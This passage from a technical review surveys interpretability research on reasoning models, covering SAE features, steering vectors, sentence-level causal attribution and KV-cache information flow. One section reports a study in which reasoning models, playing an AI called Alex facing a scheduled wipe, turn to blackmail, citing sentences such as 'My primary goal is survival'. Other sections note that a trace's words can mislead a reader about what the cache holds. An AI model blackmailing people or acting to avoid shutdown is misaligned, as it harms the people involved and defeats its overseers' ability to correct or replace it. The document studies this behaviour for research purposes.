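Gemini has up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind before it classifies the feature. It classified none of the 248 features that reached this stage as genuine reasoning features. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". Gemini classified 33 of the 40 features from R1-Distill-Llama-8B as confounds with high confidence.

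The false positive in the example is debatable, because changing a shopping plan is arguably a small piece of reasoning. The false negative is harder to dispute, because the text still contains the correction and a feature for correcting mistakes should respond to it. The criteria are strict, though, and without a feature already known to track reasoning, there is no way to check that any feature could meet them.

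### What survives the challenge

Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features that researchers select by comparing activations. Information about reasoning could still be spread over many features, or be carried by features that respond to both a cue and the reasoning around it. Their 64-token texts, about two sentences long, are too short to show whether a feature tracks reasoning across a trace. Their selection rule also differs from ReasonScore, so their candidates may not include the 46 features that Galichin and colleagues picked by hand. But those 46 are nearly as likely to respond to particular words instead of reasoning, since the search for them began with a list of words.

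Steering shows that some features affect behaviour, but not what they represent. Ma and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature that detects "wait" can make a model write the word more often, after which the model reconsiders because it has just read "Wait". The feature changes the model's behaviour even though it encodes only a word. Ward and colleagues found that backtracking vectors do more than favour one word, but an SAE feature would need to be tested for this separately.

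Ma and colleagues' own steering results add little evidence. They amplified three features in Gemma 3 12B, at one strength, and describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% or 13.6%, depending on the feature. The last two scores are below chance, so the steering probably damaged the model's output in general.

A claimed reasoning feature should therefore pass several tests. Ma and colleagues define the first three criteria, and the controls in the fourth address the problem with "wait":

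- **Specificity:** it is much more active on reasoning than on other text.
- **Resistance to cues:** typical words and phrases of reasoning don't activate it in text without reasoning.
- **Invariance:** it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning and keeps the logic.
- **Controlled steering:** amplifying it changes the reasoning more than a random feature of equal strength does, and more than directly raising the scores of words such as "wait". Researchers should count checks and corrections by their content, so that extra hesitation words don't count as success.

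Ma and colleagues report that the first three take about three hours per model, layer and dataset on a single GPU, so compute is no obstacle to running them on the 46 hand-picked features.

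## Did reasoning training build new mechanisms or reuse old ones?

Developers usually make a reasoning-trained model by further training a base model, which has only learned to predict text. If the extra training mostly reuses existing representations, probes, dictionaries and steering vectors made for the base model may still work. If the training builds new mechanisms, these older tools will miss them. SAE experiments by Galichin and colleagues suggest new features, because a dictionary fitted to the base model contained only 4% of the 46 features they had identified in the reasoning model. Several experiments with steering vectors suggest reuse instead.

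### A backtracking direction in the base model

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* compares Llama-3.1-8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the reasoning model DeepSeek made from it. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked. The researchers then ran both models on these traces and recorded activations at layer 10. For each model, they computed a difference-of-means vector by taking the mean activation about 13 to 8 tokens before a backtracking sentence and subtracting the mean over the whole dataset. This window usually includes the start of the previous sentence. In the toy trace for 17 × 6 + 8, it falls around the start of line 3, before the model writes "Wait". Vectors from this window worked better for steering than vectors from the backtracking sentence itself.

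The base model's vector made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did, and the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept, and that reasoning training taught the model to write "Wait" and backtrack in response to it.

Almost any disturbance might make a model produce hesitation words, so they also tried five other interventions: adding the mean activation, random noise, a vector for deduction, or a vector for setting up the problem, and enlarging each activation. The backtracking vector produced far more hesitation words than any of these. Random noise also had some effect, and the text stayed coherent, so part of the model's response may not depend on a specific direction.

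The logit-lens test described earlier showed that the base model's vector doesn't simply favour words such as "Wait". The later layers must therefore turn the vector into a "Wait", and they do so only in the reasoning model.

However, this direction alone does not determine whether the model backtracks. In ordinary traces it was active in many contexts, including some where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Weak steering along it had little effect. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. Its broad activity may also help explain the disagreement with the SAE results, since a sparsity penalty discourages features that are active almost everywhere, and a dictionary could easily leave such a direction out.

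### Learning only the difference

A shared direction doesn't reveal what the training added. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, isolated the addition for another pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. An ordinary transcoder imitates a whole feed-forward block, but their adapter T runs alongside the base model's block and learns only what is missing:

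MLP_reasoning(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)

Suppose that for some input the base model's block outputs (2, 1) and the reasoning model's block outputs (2, 4). The adapter then only has to output the difference, (0, 3), which is zero where the blocks agree. This makes adapters very sparse. They used between 0.1 and 10 active features per token and layer, compared with 20 to 200 for typical dictionaries that reconstruct full activations.

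The combined model takes its attention heads and embeddings from the reasoning model, so Hu and colleagues had to check that these parts don't already produce the reasoning. They measured how often each version's most likely next token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Version | Different top token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Base model's feed-forward blocks, everything else from the reasoning model | 28.5% |
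| The same with the sparsest adapter | 13.6% |
| The same with the densest adapter | 9.2% |

The mixed model showed little sign of long reasoning without an adapter. With one, it wrote traces as long as the reasoning model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain.

A language model sorted 7,000 of the adapter's 229,000 features by the texts that activated them. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% concerned behaviours typical of reasoning models. Hu and colleagues take this as a rough sign that the training added more domain knowledge than reasoning machinery. But a count gives every feature the same weight, whatever its effect on the output. The activating texts also show only when the new computation happens, and the representation that triggers it may have existed before the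 training.

The hesitation features show that the number of features can be a poor guide to their effect. On a problem from AIME 2025, the model correctly reached a sum of 70, and its most likely next token was "Wait". The two main groups of adapter features in that token's attribution graph were hesitation output features, which promote words such as "Wait", and template features, which respond only to formatting tokens in the prompt or at the very start of the reasoning. The template features' activity therefore can't depend on whether the model later makes a mistake. The rest of the input to the hesitation features came from the text through the base model's own computation, which fits Ward and colleagues' account. Earlier hesitation words in the trace also made another "Wait" more likely.

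The graph showed no meaningful influence from the "70" and no adapter features for checking an answer or being unsure of it. Graphs for other hesitations looked similar. This suggests that the model often writes "Wait" without having found a reason to doubt its answer. But the graph treats the base model's feed-forward blocks as a path between features, so it would not show a check inside those blocks as a separate step. The adapter also does not explain changes to attention.

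Hu and colleagues then tested the two groups over whole traces. They found 4,812 hesitation output features and 811 template features, 2.4% of the total. Removing both groups reduced the rate of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per thousand tokens and the average response from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. In the mixed model without an adapter, adding only the template features raised the rate from almost zero to 0.2, and adding only the output features raised it to 1.5. Adding both raised it to 8.2, more than the full adapter produces, so the two groups interact. Changing as many as 50,000 random features had a smaller effect.

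Removing the features left accuracy unchanged on MATH-500, AMC 2023 and GPQA Diamond, but reduced it from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Vitenko's doubt vectors likewise did the most harm on hard problems.

### Steering a base model through a whole solution

If the base model already has the skills, it should be possible to call them up without changing its weights. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried this with a hybrid in which the base model writes the text and a reasoning model decides when to steer it:

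1. A very small SAE groups the sentences of reasoning traces by their average activations. It has only about 15 features, so each works as a category, such as applying a known formula.
2. For each category, the researchers train a steering vector that makes the base model more likely to write the reasoning model's next sentence and less likely to write its own.
3. They train one more vector, which they call the bias vector, on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning, to capture its general manner.
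4. During generation, the reasoning model reads the text so far, the SAE picks a category from its activations, and the software adds the matching vector to the base model.

The share of the gap that the hybrid recovers is

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

| Reasoning model | Base, MATH-500 | Hybrid | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
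| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% | no gap |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% | 65% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% | 82% |
| QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% | 58% |

The GSM8K percentages for the three largest models are based on gaps of only 2 to 4 points. The MATH-500 figures aren't exact either, since the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, has scores 4 points apart in the last two rows.

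In the best case, QwQ-32B on MATH-500, the software steered only 12% of the tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Their controls suggest that timing explains only part of the gain. The bias vector alone, which pushes the model generally towards the style of a reasoning trace, raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%, or 58% of the gap. Adding the category vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random directions gave 77.2%. Using the right vectors at the right moments added about another 7 points.

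Some of the reasoning model's knowledge could also enter the text through token selection, because the software tries several steering strengths and keeps the token to which the reasoning model assigns the highest probability. If the control with random directions used the same selection, this effect is probably small, because those directions scored barely higher than the bias vector alone.

### Training only the vectors

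The hybrid needs a reasoning model beside it. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, removed that need by training steering vectors directly with reinforcement learning. They added one vector per layer, the same at every token, and froze all the original weights. For Llama-3.1-8B this means training 131,072 numbers in a model of 8 billion. The table compares the result with reinforcement learning on all the weights, with training and test problems from the same dataset:

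| Model | Dataset | Before training | Vectors only | All weights | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 116% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 70.4% | 88% |
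| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 52.4% | 92% |

These shares are large, but the scores before training are misleadingly low because an answer counted only if the model put it in `\boxed{}`, the LaTeX command that marks the final result. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Venhoff and colleagues measured 27.8% on MATH-500 for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B and 66.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Both scores are slightly above what the trained vectors achieved, and the Llama score matches full training. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts and grading. Still, much of the gain in the table probably comes from learning to work in steps and present the answer correctly, and that part is weak evidence about the mechanisms of long reasoning.

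A follow-up supports this suspicion. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at a single layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At the last layer, the vector closed more than half of the gap to full training. A last-layer vector can only change the scores of output words, and this one mainly raised the probability that the answer begins with "To". Adding "To" after each prompt raised the untrained model's score by 10 to 11 points, which is about three quarters of the vector's gain and more than a third of the gain from full training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

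Vectors at other layers affect more than the opening. One at the second-to-last layer worked mostly through the final feed-forward block and favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution", which may keep the model from ending too early.

Sinii and colleagues also tested whether vectors trained on one model work on related models. Vectors from base Qwen2.5-7B gave the instruction-tuned version 55% of the gain it got from its own vectors, and the mathematics version 32%. Vectors from the mathematics version made the instruction-tuned one worse. Between base Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version, transferred vectors gave 74% of the gain in one direction and 28% in the other. A tool from a related model can therefore be useful, but it needs to be tested on the new model first.

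### Distillation and reinforcement learning may differ

Most of this evidence comes from small models trained by distillation. A distilled model imitates traces that may contain steps it would rarely produce itself. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own text, so it should rely more on existing skills.

The 2026 revision of Venhoff and colleagues' paper supports this. It includes the Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5 base models of up to 32 billion parameters. The hybrid recovers about 76% of the gap for pairs trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled pairs. The second figure is far below what the first version reported for the larger distilled models, which makes the original claim hard to maintain for distillation.

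The two kinds of evidence for reuse come from different models. Ward and colleagues and Hu and colleagues traced internal mechanisms, but only in distilled models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Ward and colleagues call their result an existence proof. The hybrid works best on models trained by reinforcement learning, but it shows what a base model can do under steering, and the reasoning model may do the same thing by other means. Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but on one mathematics dataset at a time and on models of at most 8 billion parameters. None of these studies covers a model at or above the scale of DeepSeek-R1, where much longer training could build mechanisms that a short run doesn't. Nearly all the accuracy tests are in mathematics.

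A direction from the base model takes little effort to try on the reasoning model. A dictionary from the base model is riskier to reuse, because it has no features for whatever the reasoning training added. An adapter avoids this problem because it describes what the training added, but researchers must train a new one for each pair of models.

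## Which steps of a trace cause what follows?

Hu and colleagues identified the features that produced one "Wait", but their graph doesn't show whether the word changed the model's answer. To find out, a researcher has to alter the trace and see what follows. Bogdan and colleagues did this for whole sentences, the unit they prefer to tokens and paragraphs. They call the sentences with outsized influence "thought anchors" and look for them in three ways.

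They took one correct and one incorrect trace by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B for each of their ten MATH problems, and used GPT-4o to label every sentence by its function. The most common function was computation (32.7% of sentences), followed by recalling facts (20.1%), planning (15.5%) and managing uncertainty (14.0%), which includes backtracking. A linear probe on the last layer's activations could distinguish these functions fairly well, which gives some support to using sentences as units.

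### Resampling from a sentence

The main method compares the model's final answers with and without a sentence S:

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model continue to a final answer, 100 times. Each continuation begins with some new sentence T.
2. Do the same from just after S. These runs keep S, and they also serve as step 1 for the next sentence.
3. Drop the runs from step 1 in which T means much the same as S. A small embedding model turns both sentences into vectors, and T counts as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8.
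4. Compare the two sets of answers by their KL divergence, where p(a) is the share of answer a without S and q(a) its share with S:

importance(S) = Σ_a p(a) · log( p(a) / q(a) )

Line 4 of the toy trace for 17 × 6 + 8 is the correction that begins with "Wait". If 90% of the runs that keep it end at 110 and 10% at 100, and runs that continue differently have the opposite shares, its importance is 0.1 · log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 · log(0.9/0.1) = 1.76. Without the filter in step 3, the 30% of runs that write the correction again would count as runs without it, and the figure would fall to 0.91. But if 95 of 100 runs produce nearly the same sentence again, the filter leaves only five for the comparison, and the estimate is very noisy.

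By this measure, sentences that plan or manage uncertainty matter more than those that recall facts or compute. Bogdan and colleagues found the same pattern in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

An older method gives a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence, adds "Therefore, the final answer is" and records the immediate answer. Computation ranks highest, because a calculation often produces the number that the model gives. But an earlier plan may have made that calculation almost inevitable. Forced answers don't capture this influence, because the number hasn't yet appeared in the trace when the model writes the plan.

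The same resampled runs also show how a sentence affects later ones. For a later sentence F,

importance(S → F) = P(F appears, given S) − P(F appears, given a different sentence)

In one problem, the model had to find how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. After computing a difference of 89, it wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." This sentence raised the probability of five later checks by 25 to 32 percentage points each. The final answer was still wrong, so a sentence can strongly affect what the model does next without improving the result.

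### Attention between sentences

The two other methods examine the model's internals. One measures which earlier sentences the attention heads focus on. For each head, Bogdan and colleagues averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much attention each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences. The researchers called these receiver heads and detected them by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has a few extreme values. The 16 strongest receiver heads attended most to planning, uncertainty and self-checking sentences, and little to computation.

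Attention alone doesn't show that these heads matter, so the researchers also disabled some of them. On 32 problems, the model's accuracy fell from 64% to 28% when they disabled the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, and to 37% when they disabled 512 mostly different heads in the same layers. The difference between the two results was statistically significant, but 512 heads is more than a quarter of the model's total, and the difference was small with 256 heads. Bogdan and colleagues also found that R1-Distill-Qwen-14B focused more narrowly than its base model, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B did not. A sentence's position also complicates the scores, because later sentences compete with more earlier ones for attention.

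The third method, attention suppression, blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and leaves the text unchanged. It then measures how much the next-token probabilities shift in each later sentence. This should isolate direct effects better than resampling. If sentence A leads to B and B leads to C, resampling A can also change B, so the measured effect on C includes the effect through B. Suppression keeps the words of B fixed. Some indirect effect remains, because the tokens of B can't attend to A either, which changes the keys and values they store for C. Blocking attention may also put the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, so the researchers compared the results with those from resampling.

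The methods agree only weakly. Averaged over traces, the rank correlation was 0.22 between receiver-head attention and resampling, 0.19 between receiver-head attention and suppression, and 0.20 between suppression and resampling, rising to 0.34 for sentences less than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. The correlations were positive in nearly every trace, but a rank correlation of 0.2 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, so one method can't replace another for judging a particular sentence.

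### When a removed idea comes back

Resampling a sentence once may not remove its content. If the model doesn't write "Wait" after line 3 of the toy trace, it may do so after the next line and correct the answer anyway. The original sentence would then look unimportant even though the correction decided the outcome.

Macar and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied blackmail. They gave four reasoning models a scenario from earlier work in which an AI system called Alex reads a company's emails. The emails show that the new technology chief will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. They collected 20 traces from each model that led to blackmail, and resampled every sentence 100 times. All kinds of sentences were about equally important by the original measure.

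They therefore resampled repeatedly. After each new continuation, the software looks for the sentence most similar to the removed one. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it cuts the trace at that point and resamples again. The number of rounds until the idea stays away is the sentence's resilience. A stricter importance measure then uses only runs in which the idea never returns:

importance⁺⁺(S) = KL( answers when nothing like S appears from that point on ‖ answers with S )

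Self-preservation sentences, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the least resilient in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of all runs ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 would correspond to a change of about three percentage points. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also made almost no difference. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence.

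The result for planning partly follows from the measure, because a run that contains no blackmail plan is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever caused the plan to be missing. This objection doesn't explain the low score for self-preservation. But deleting a statement about survival from the trace leaves the prompt unchanged. The prompt still contains the announcement of the wipe and an instruction to consider what the model's situation implies for its ability to pursue its goals, so the motive could influence the model's behavior without appearing in the trace.

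In their abstract, Macar and colleagues say that self-preservation statements are not a meaningful driver of blackmail. In the discussion, they more cautiously call this a null finding that can't settle whether self-preservation occurs inside the model.

### Sentences the model would not have written

A researcher can also test a step by inserting a sentence by hand. This takes much less work, but the model may not respond to the insertion as it would to a sentence it generated itself. In one example, the researchers add "Actually, I'm not sure about this" after a sentence stating that only the technology chief can start the wipe. The text the model generates next discusses his keycard and doesn't address the doubt.

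Macar and colleagues compared such edits with sentences that the model produced itself. They resampled from the chosen point and kept candidates with the intended meaning, such as doubt, an ethical concern or a call to pause. Handwritten sentences and sentences copied from other traces barely changed how often the models turned to blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour entirely. The next table gives the share of insertions that had no visible effect on the text just after them:

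| Source of the sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different trace | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

On mathematics the order is reversed, and the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. In decision-making, a failed handwritten edit is therefore weak evidence that a step doesn't matter, but this may not apply to mathematics.

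### Influence without a turning point

A few sentences don't always matter much more than the rest, although the search for anchors assumes they do. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and picked 40 traces in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the first i sentences of each trace after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue from there 100 times.

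As Macar and colleagues moved more of the trace, the model gave the hinted answer more often. The increase was usually gradual, without a jump at any one sentence. Across all its traces, the model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices. Removing the top-ranked sentence from such a trace would leave most of the bias in place.

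### What resampling costs

Consider a trace of 5,000 tokens and 150 sentences. From an average sentence, about 2,500 tokens remain, so 100 runs from every sentence require

150 × 100 × 2,500 = 37.5 million tokens,

or 7,500 times the length of the original trace. Twenty such traces would take 750 million. Repeated resampling adds to this, because every idea that returns needs another round. Macar and colleagues name the cost as the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it runs.

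Small effects are harder to detect with fewer runs. When an answer is right half the time, its accuracy measured over 100 runs has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of about 7 points, which rises to about 22 with ten runs per set.

Another option is to spread the runs over many traces. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether a job candidate deserved an interview, collected 500 traces for each version of a résumé, and resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged their effects. For one résumé, sentences mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. This design needs five times as many runs as resampling each sentence of a single trace 100 times, but it shows how the model handles the prompt in general. It can't identify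 which sentence mattered in a particular trace.

### Fitting an equation to one trace

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, avoid generating any new text. Their method, AttriCoT, divides the prompt into S units and the output into T units, usually paragraphs. It then asks how much each earlier unit contributes to the probability of a later one, exactly as the model wrote it:

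L_t = γ_t + Σ_s α_{s,t} x_s + Σ_{τ<t} β_{τ,t} y_τ + u_t

L_t is the average log probability per token of output unit t. Each x_s or y_τ is 1 if that prompt or output unit is present and 0 if it is missing. The coefficients α and β are the importance scores, γ_t is the value of L_t with no earlier text, and u_t stands for anything outside the equation. Causal researchers call this a structural equation because it describes how a variable responds when someone sets the variables before it.

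By default, the software estimates the scores by deleting one unit at a time and running the remaining text through the model. The regression then has an exact solution, in which β_{τ,t} is the drop in unit t's log probability when unit τ is deleted. For example, if "102 plus 8 is 110" has an average log probability of −0.1 in the full toy trace and −2.1 without line 4, then line 4's score for that sentence is 2.0.

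This takes S + T forward passes. With ten units in the prompt and 150 in the output, the model processes 160 versions of a 5,000-token text, or about 800,000 tokens, compared with 37.5 million for resampling. Processing existing text is also much faster per token than generating new text, because the model can process the tokens in parallel.

Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-ranked earlier units, up to 20% of them, and measuring how much less probable the later unit became. The area under the resulting curve is larger if a ranking puts the influential units first. They compared AttriCoT with a version of Bogdan and colleagues' suppression method that deletes sentences, and with asking a language model to rank the units:

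| Dataset | Model | AttriCoT | Suppression method | Best prompted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |
| MATH-500 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 256.1 | 221.3 | 170.1 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 147.6 | 134.4 | 83.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 347.6 | 335.3 | 167.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | Qwen3-8B | 291.7 | 292.4 | 156.2 |

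AttriCoT scored highest in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the exception is in the last row. But the test favours AttriCoT because it ranks units by the same quantity the curve measures, which is how much deleting them lowers the log probability of the later text. No ranking could do better for a single deletion. The suppression method instead measures any change in the next-token probabilities, including changes that make the written text more likely. The results still show that the effects of single deletions predict the effects of deleting several units reasonably well, and that asking a language model for a ranking works much worse.

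Adding up separate contributions fails when two units carry the same information. If a trace states twice that 17 × 6 is 102, deleting either statement has little effect, so both score near zero, even though deleting both would have a large effect. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of linear equations. A version that also deletes random pairs takes twice as many passes and scored only slightly better in most cases. Its equation still has no term for the combined effect of a pair.

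The scores also cover only the text the model wrote. They can explain why a particular sentence was likely, but not what the model would have written without an earlier step.

### When the answer stops changing

Forced answers miss the influence of plans, but they suit a narrower question, namely when a model settles on its answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses them to find that point in traces from gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B-A4B, open models from OpenAI, Alibaba and Google. After each sentence i, the researchers end the reasoning, prompt for an answer and record p_i, the probability of the most likely first token. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

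i* = the i that maximises p_i − p_{i−1}

Every trace has a largest rise, so the formula always returns a boundary. The size of that rise is the evidence that the boundary marks something real. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence stayed high afterwards.

The position of the boundary depended mostly on the model. It came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in gemma-4-26B-A4B, depending on the dataset, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. The paper shows the position for Qwen3-14B only in a chart. These figures exclude problems that the models solved without reasoning and traces in which reasoning raised confidence by less than 0.5, so they don't show how much text the models produce on easy questions.

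The researchers call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers by up to 5 in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 and prompted for an answer again. They either cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers before it, or kept the whole trace and changed only numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Answer unchanged, errors before the boundary | Answer unchanged, errors after it |
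|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Errors before the boundary did far more damage, but the comparison is uneven because the model had no later text that might have corrected them. Text after the boundary can still affect the answer, which changed in 28% of cases when half of the numbers in that text were wrong (last column).

Sentences began with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so a reader can't tell from these words whether the answer is settled. The researchers also warn against treating the later text as useless, since it could affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions.

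### What each method calls a cause

The methods answer different questions about the same sentence. For a trace with 150 sentences and 5,000 tokens, they compare as follows:

| Method | What the researcher changes | What counts as an effect | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The sentence and everything after it | Different final answers or later sentences | 37.5 million generated tokens |
| Receiver heads | Nothing | No effect measured, only attention from later sentences | One forward pass over the trace |
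| Attention suppression | Access to the sentence from later tokens | Different next-token probabilities in the existing text | 150 passes |
| AttriCoT | The sentence, with the rest of the text kept | Lower probability of the later text as written | About 160 passes |
| Forced answers | Everything after the sentence | A different immediate answer | 151 short answers |

In one of Bogdan and colleagues' traces, the model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four bits and gets 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model expresses some doubt about leading zeros in sentence 12, proposes converting the number to decimal first in sentence 13, and reaches 19 in sentence 41.

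Under resampling, sentence 13 affects the final answer more than any other sentence in the trace. Without it, many runs stay with the digits and end at 20. Forcing an answer right after sentence 13 doesn't reveal this effect, because the sentence only makes a proposal and the model has no reason yet to give a different number. Under attention suppression, sentence 12 stands out instead. It has strong links to sentence 43, where the model restates the result of 19, and to sentence 66, where the model attributes the conflict to the leading zeros. Sentence 12 therefore did more than sentence 13 to shape the later explanation.

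The methods would probably also disagree about when the model settled on its answer. If forced to answer right after sentence 41, the model would most likely give 19, which suggests a commitment boundary around there. But the model is still working out which of its two results is correct after that point, and resampled runs didn't all reach the right answer until after sentence 73. A model that would give an answer if stopped can still have a fair chance of changing it if it continues.

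The two measures also differ on self-checking sentences, which receive much attention from receiver heads but have low importance under resampling. These sentences tend to come in the second half of a trace, when the answer is often nearly settled. A check that confirms a result gives later sentences something to refer to but doesn't change the final answer.

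## How does a model carry information across a long trace?

Deleting a sentence from a trace removes both its words and the keys and values that the model stored while processing them. Either can carry a result to later tokens, but a reader sees only the words.

### Words and stored vectors

A model carries information across a long trace through each sampled token, whose embedding enters the next forward pass at the bottom layer, and through the key-value cache, which later positions attend to at each layer.

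The cache lets a later token use a result that the model never wrote. Suppose the text reads "17 times 6, plus 8, is" and the model continues with 110:

1. At the comma after "6", attention heads collect the 17 and the 6. By layer 20, the product, 102, is in the residual stream.
2. Layer 21 stores a key and a value computed from that stream.
3. At "is", a head in layer 21 attends to the comma and copies the 102 into the stream there.
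4. Higher layers add the 8, and the output layer favours 110.

A result cached at layer 20 is available to later positions only from layer 21 upwards. A chain of unwritten steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers (48 in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B), however many tokens lie in between. Text doesn't have this limit, because a written result such as "102" re-enters the model at the first layer and all 48 layers can use it. So long calculations have to pass through sampled tokens at some point, unless the model feeds its vectors back in as input, as latent reasoning models do.

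*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports stored conclusions of this kind in prompts. When a field in the prompt determined a decision, the model computed the conclusion at punctuation marks and line breaks after the field. A few attention heads in late layers then read the conclusion from those positions, and the field itself accounted for under 1% of the decision. These experiments concern prompts, but the same mechanism may operate in reasoning traces, since the model processes them with the same layers and attention heads and they also contain many line breaks.

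### A million bits per token

In Llama-3.1-8B, each token adds a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 8 key-value heads in each of 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

2 × 128 × 8 × 32 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB

per token, or about 1.3 GB for a trace of 10,000 tokens. The sampled token is one choice out of about 128,000, which is at most 17 bits. The cache grows by about a million bits in the same step, some 60,000 times as many.

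This capacity is weak evidence of how the model uses the cache. In ordinary generation, the text and the parameters determine the entire cache, so software could delete it and recompute the same vectors. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the tokens as the only state that lasts from one pass to the next. It compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who can add one word every ten seconds and then loses all memory. The words may mean something different to that person than to a visitor. A program that computes the Catalan numbers 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, each from the ones before it, could write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 instead and subtract 10 before each calculation. So the text can mislead a reader, and the cache can still hold results that nobody can read off the text, such as the 102 at the comma.

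A model may also fail to retrieve a result it has stored. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026) studies storage separately from use by freezing a model and changing only how its cache is read. For an assignment such as a = b + 1, a trained reader could recover the values of a and b from the cache at that line's positions, but not the values of variables the line didn't mention. The original model rarely retrieved the stored values.

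### Summaries that contain more than their words

If software deletes part of the text after the model has processed it, the remaining text no longer determines the cache. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. The software then deletes the block's keys and values but keeps the summary's, which the model computed while it could still attend to the block. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194.

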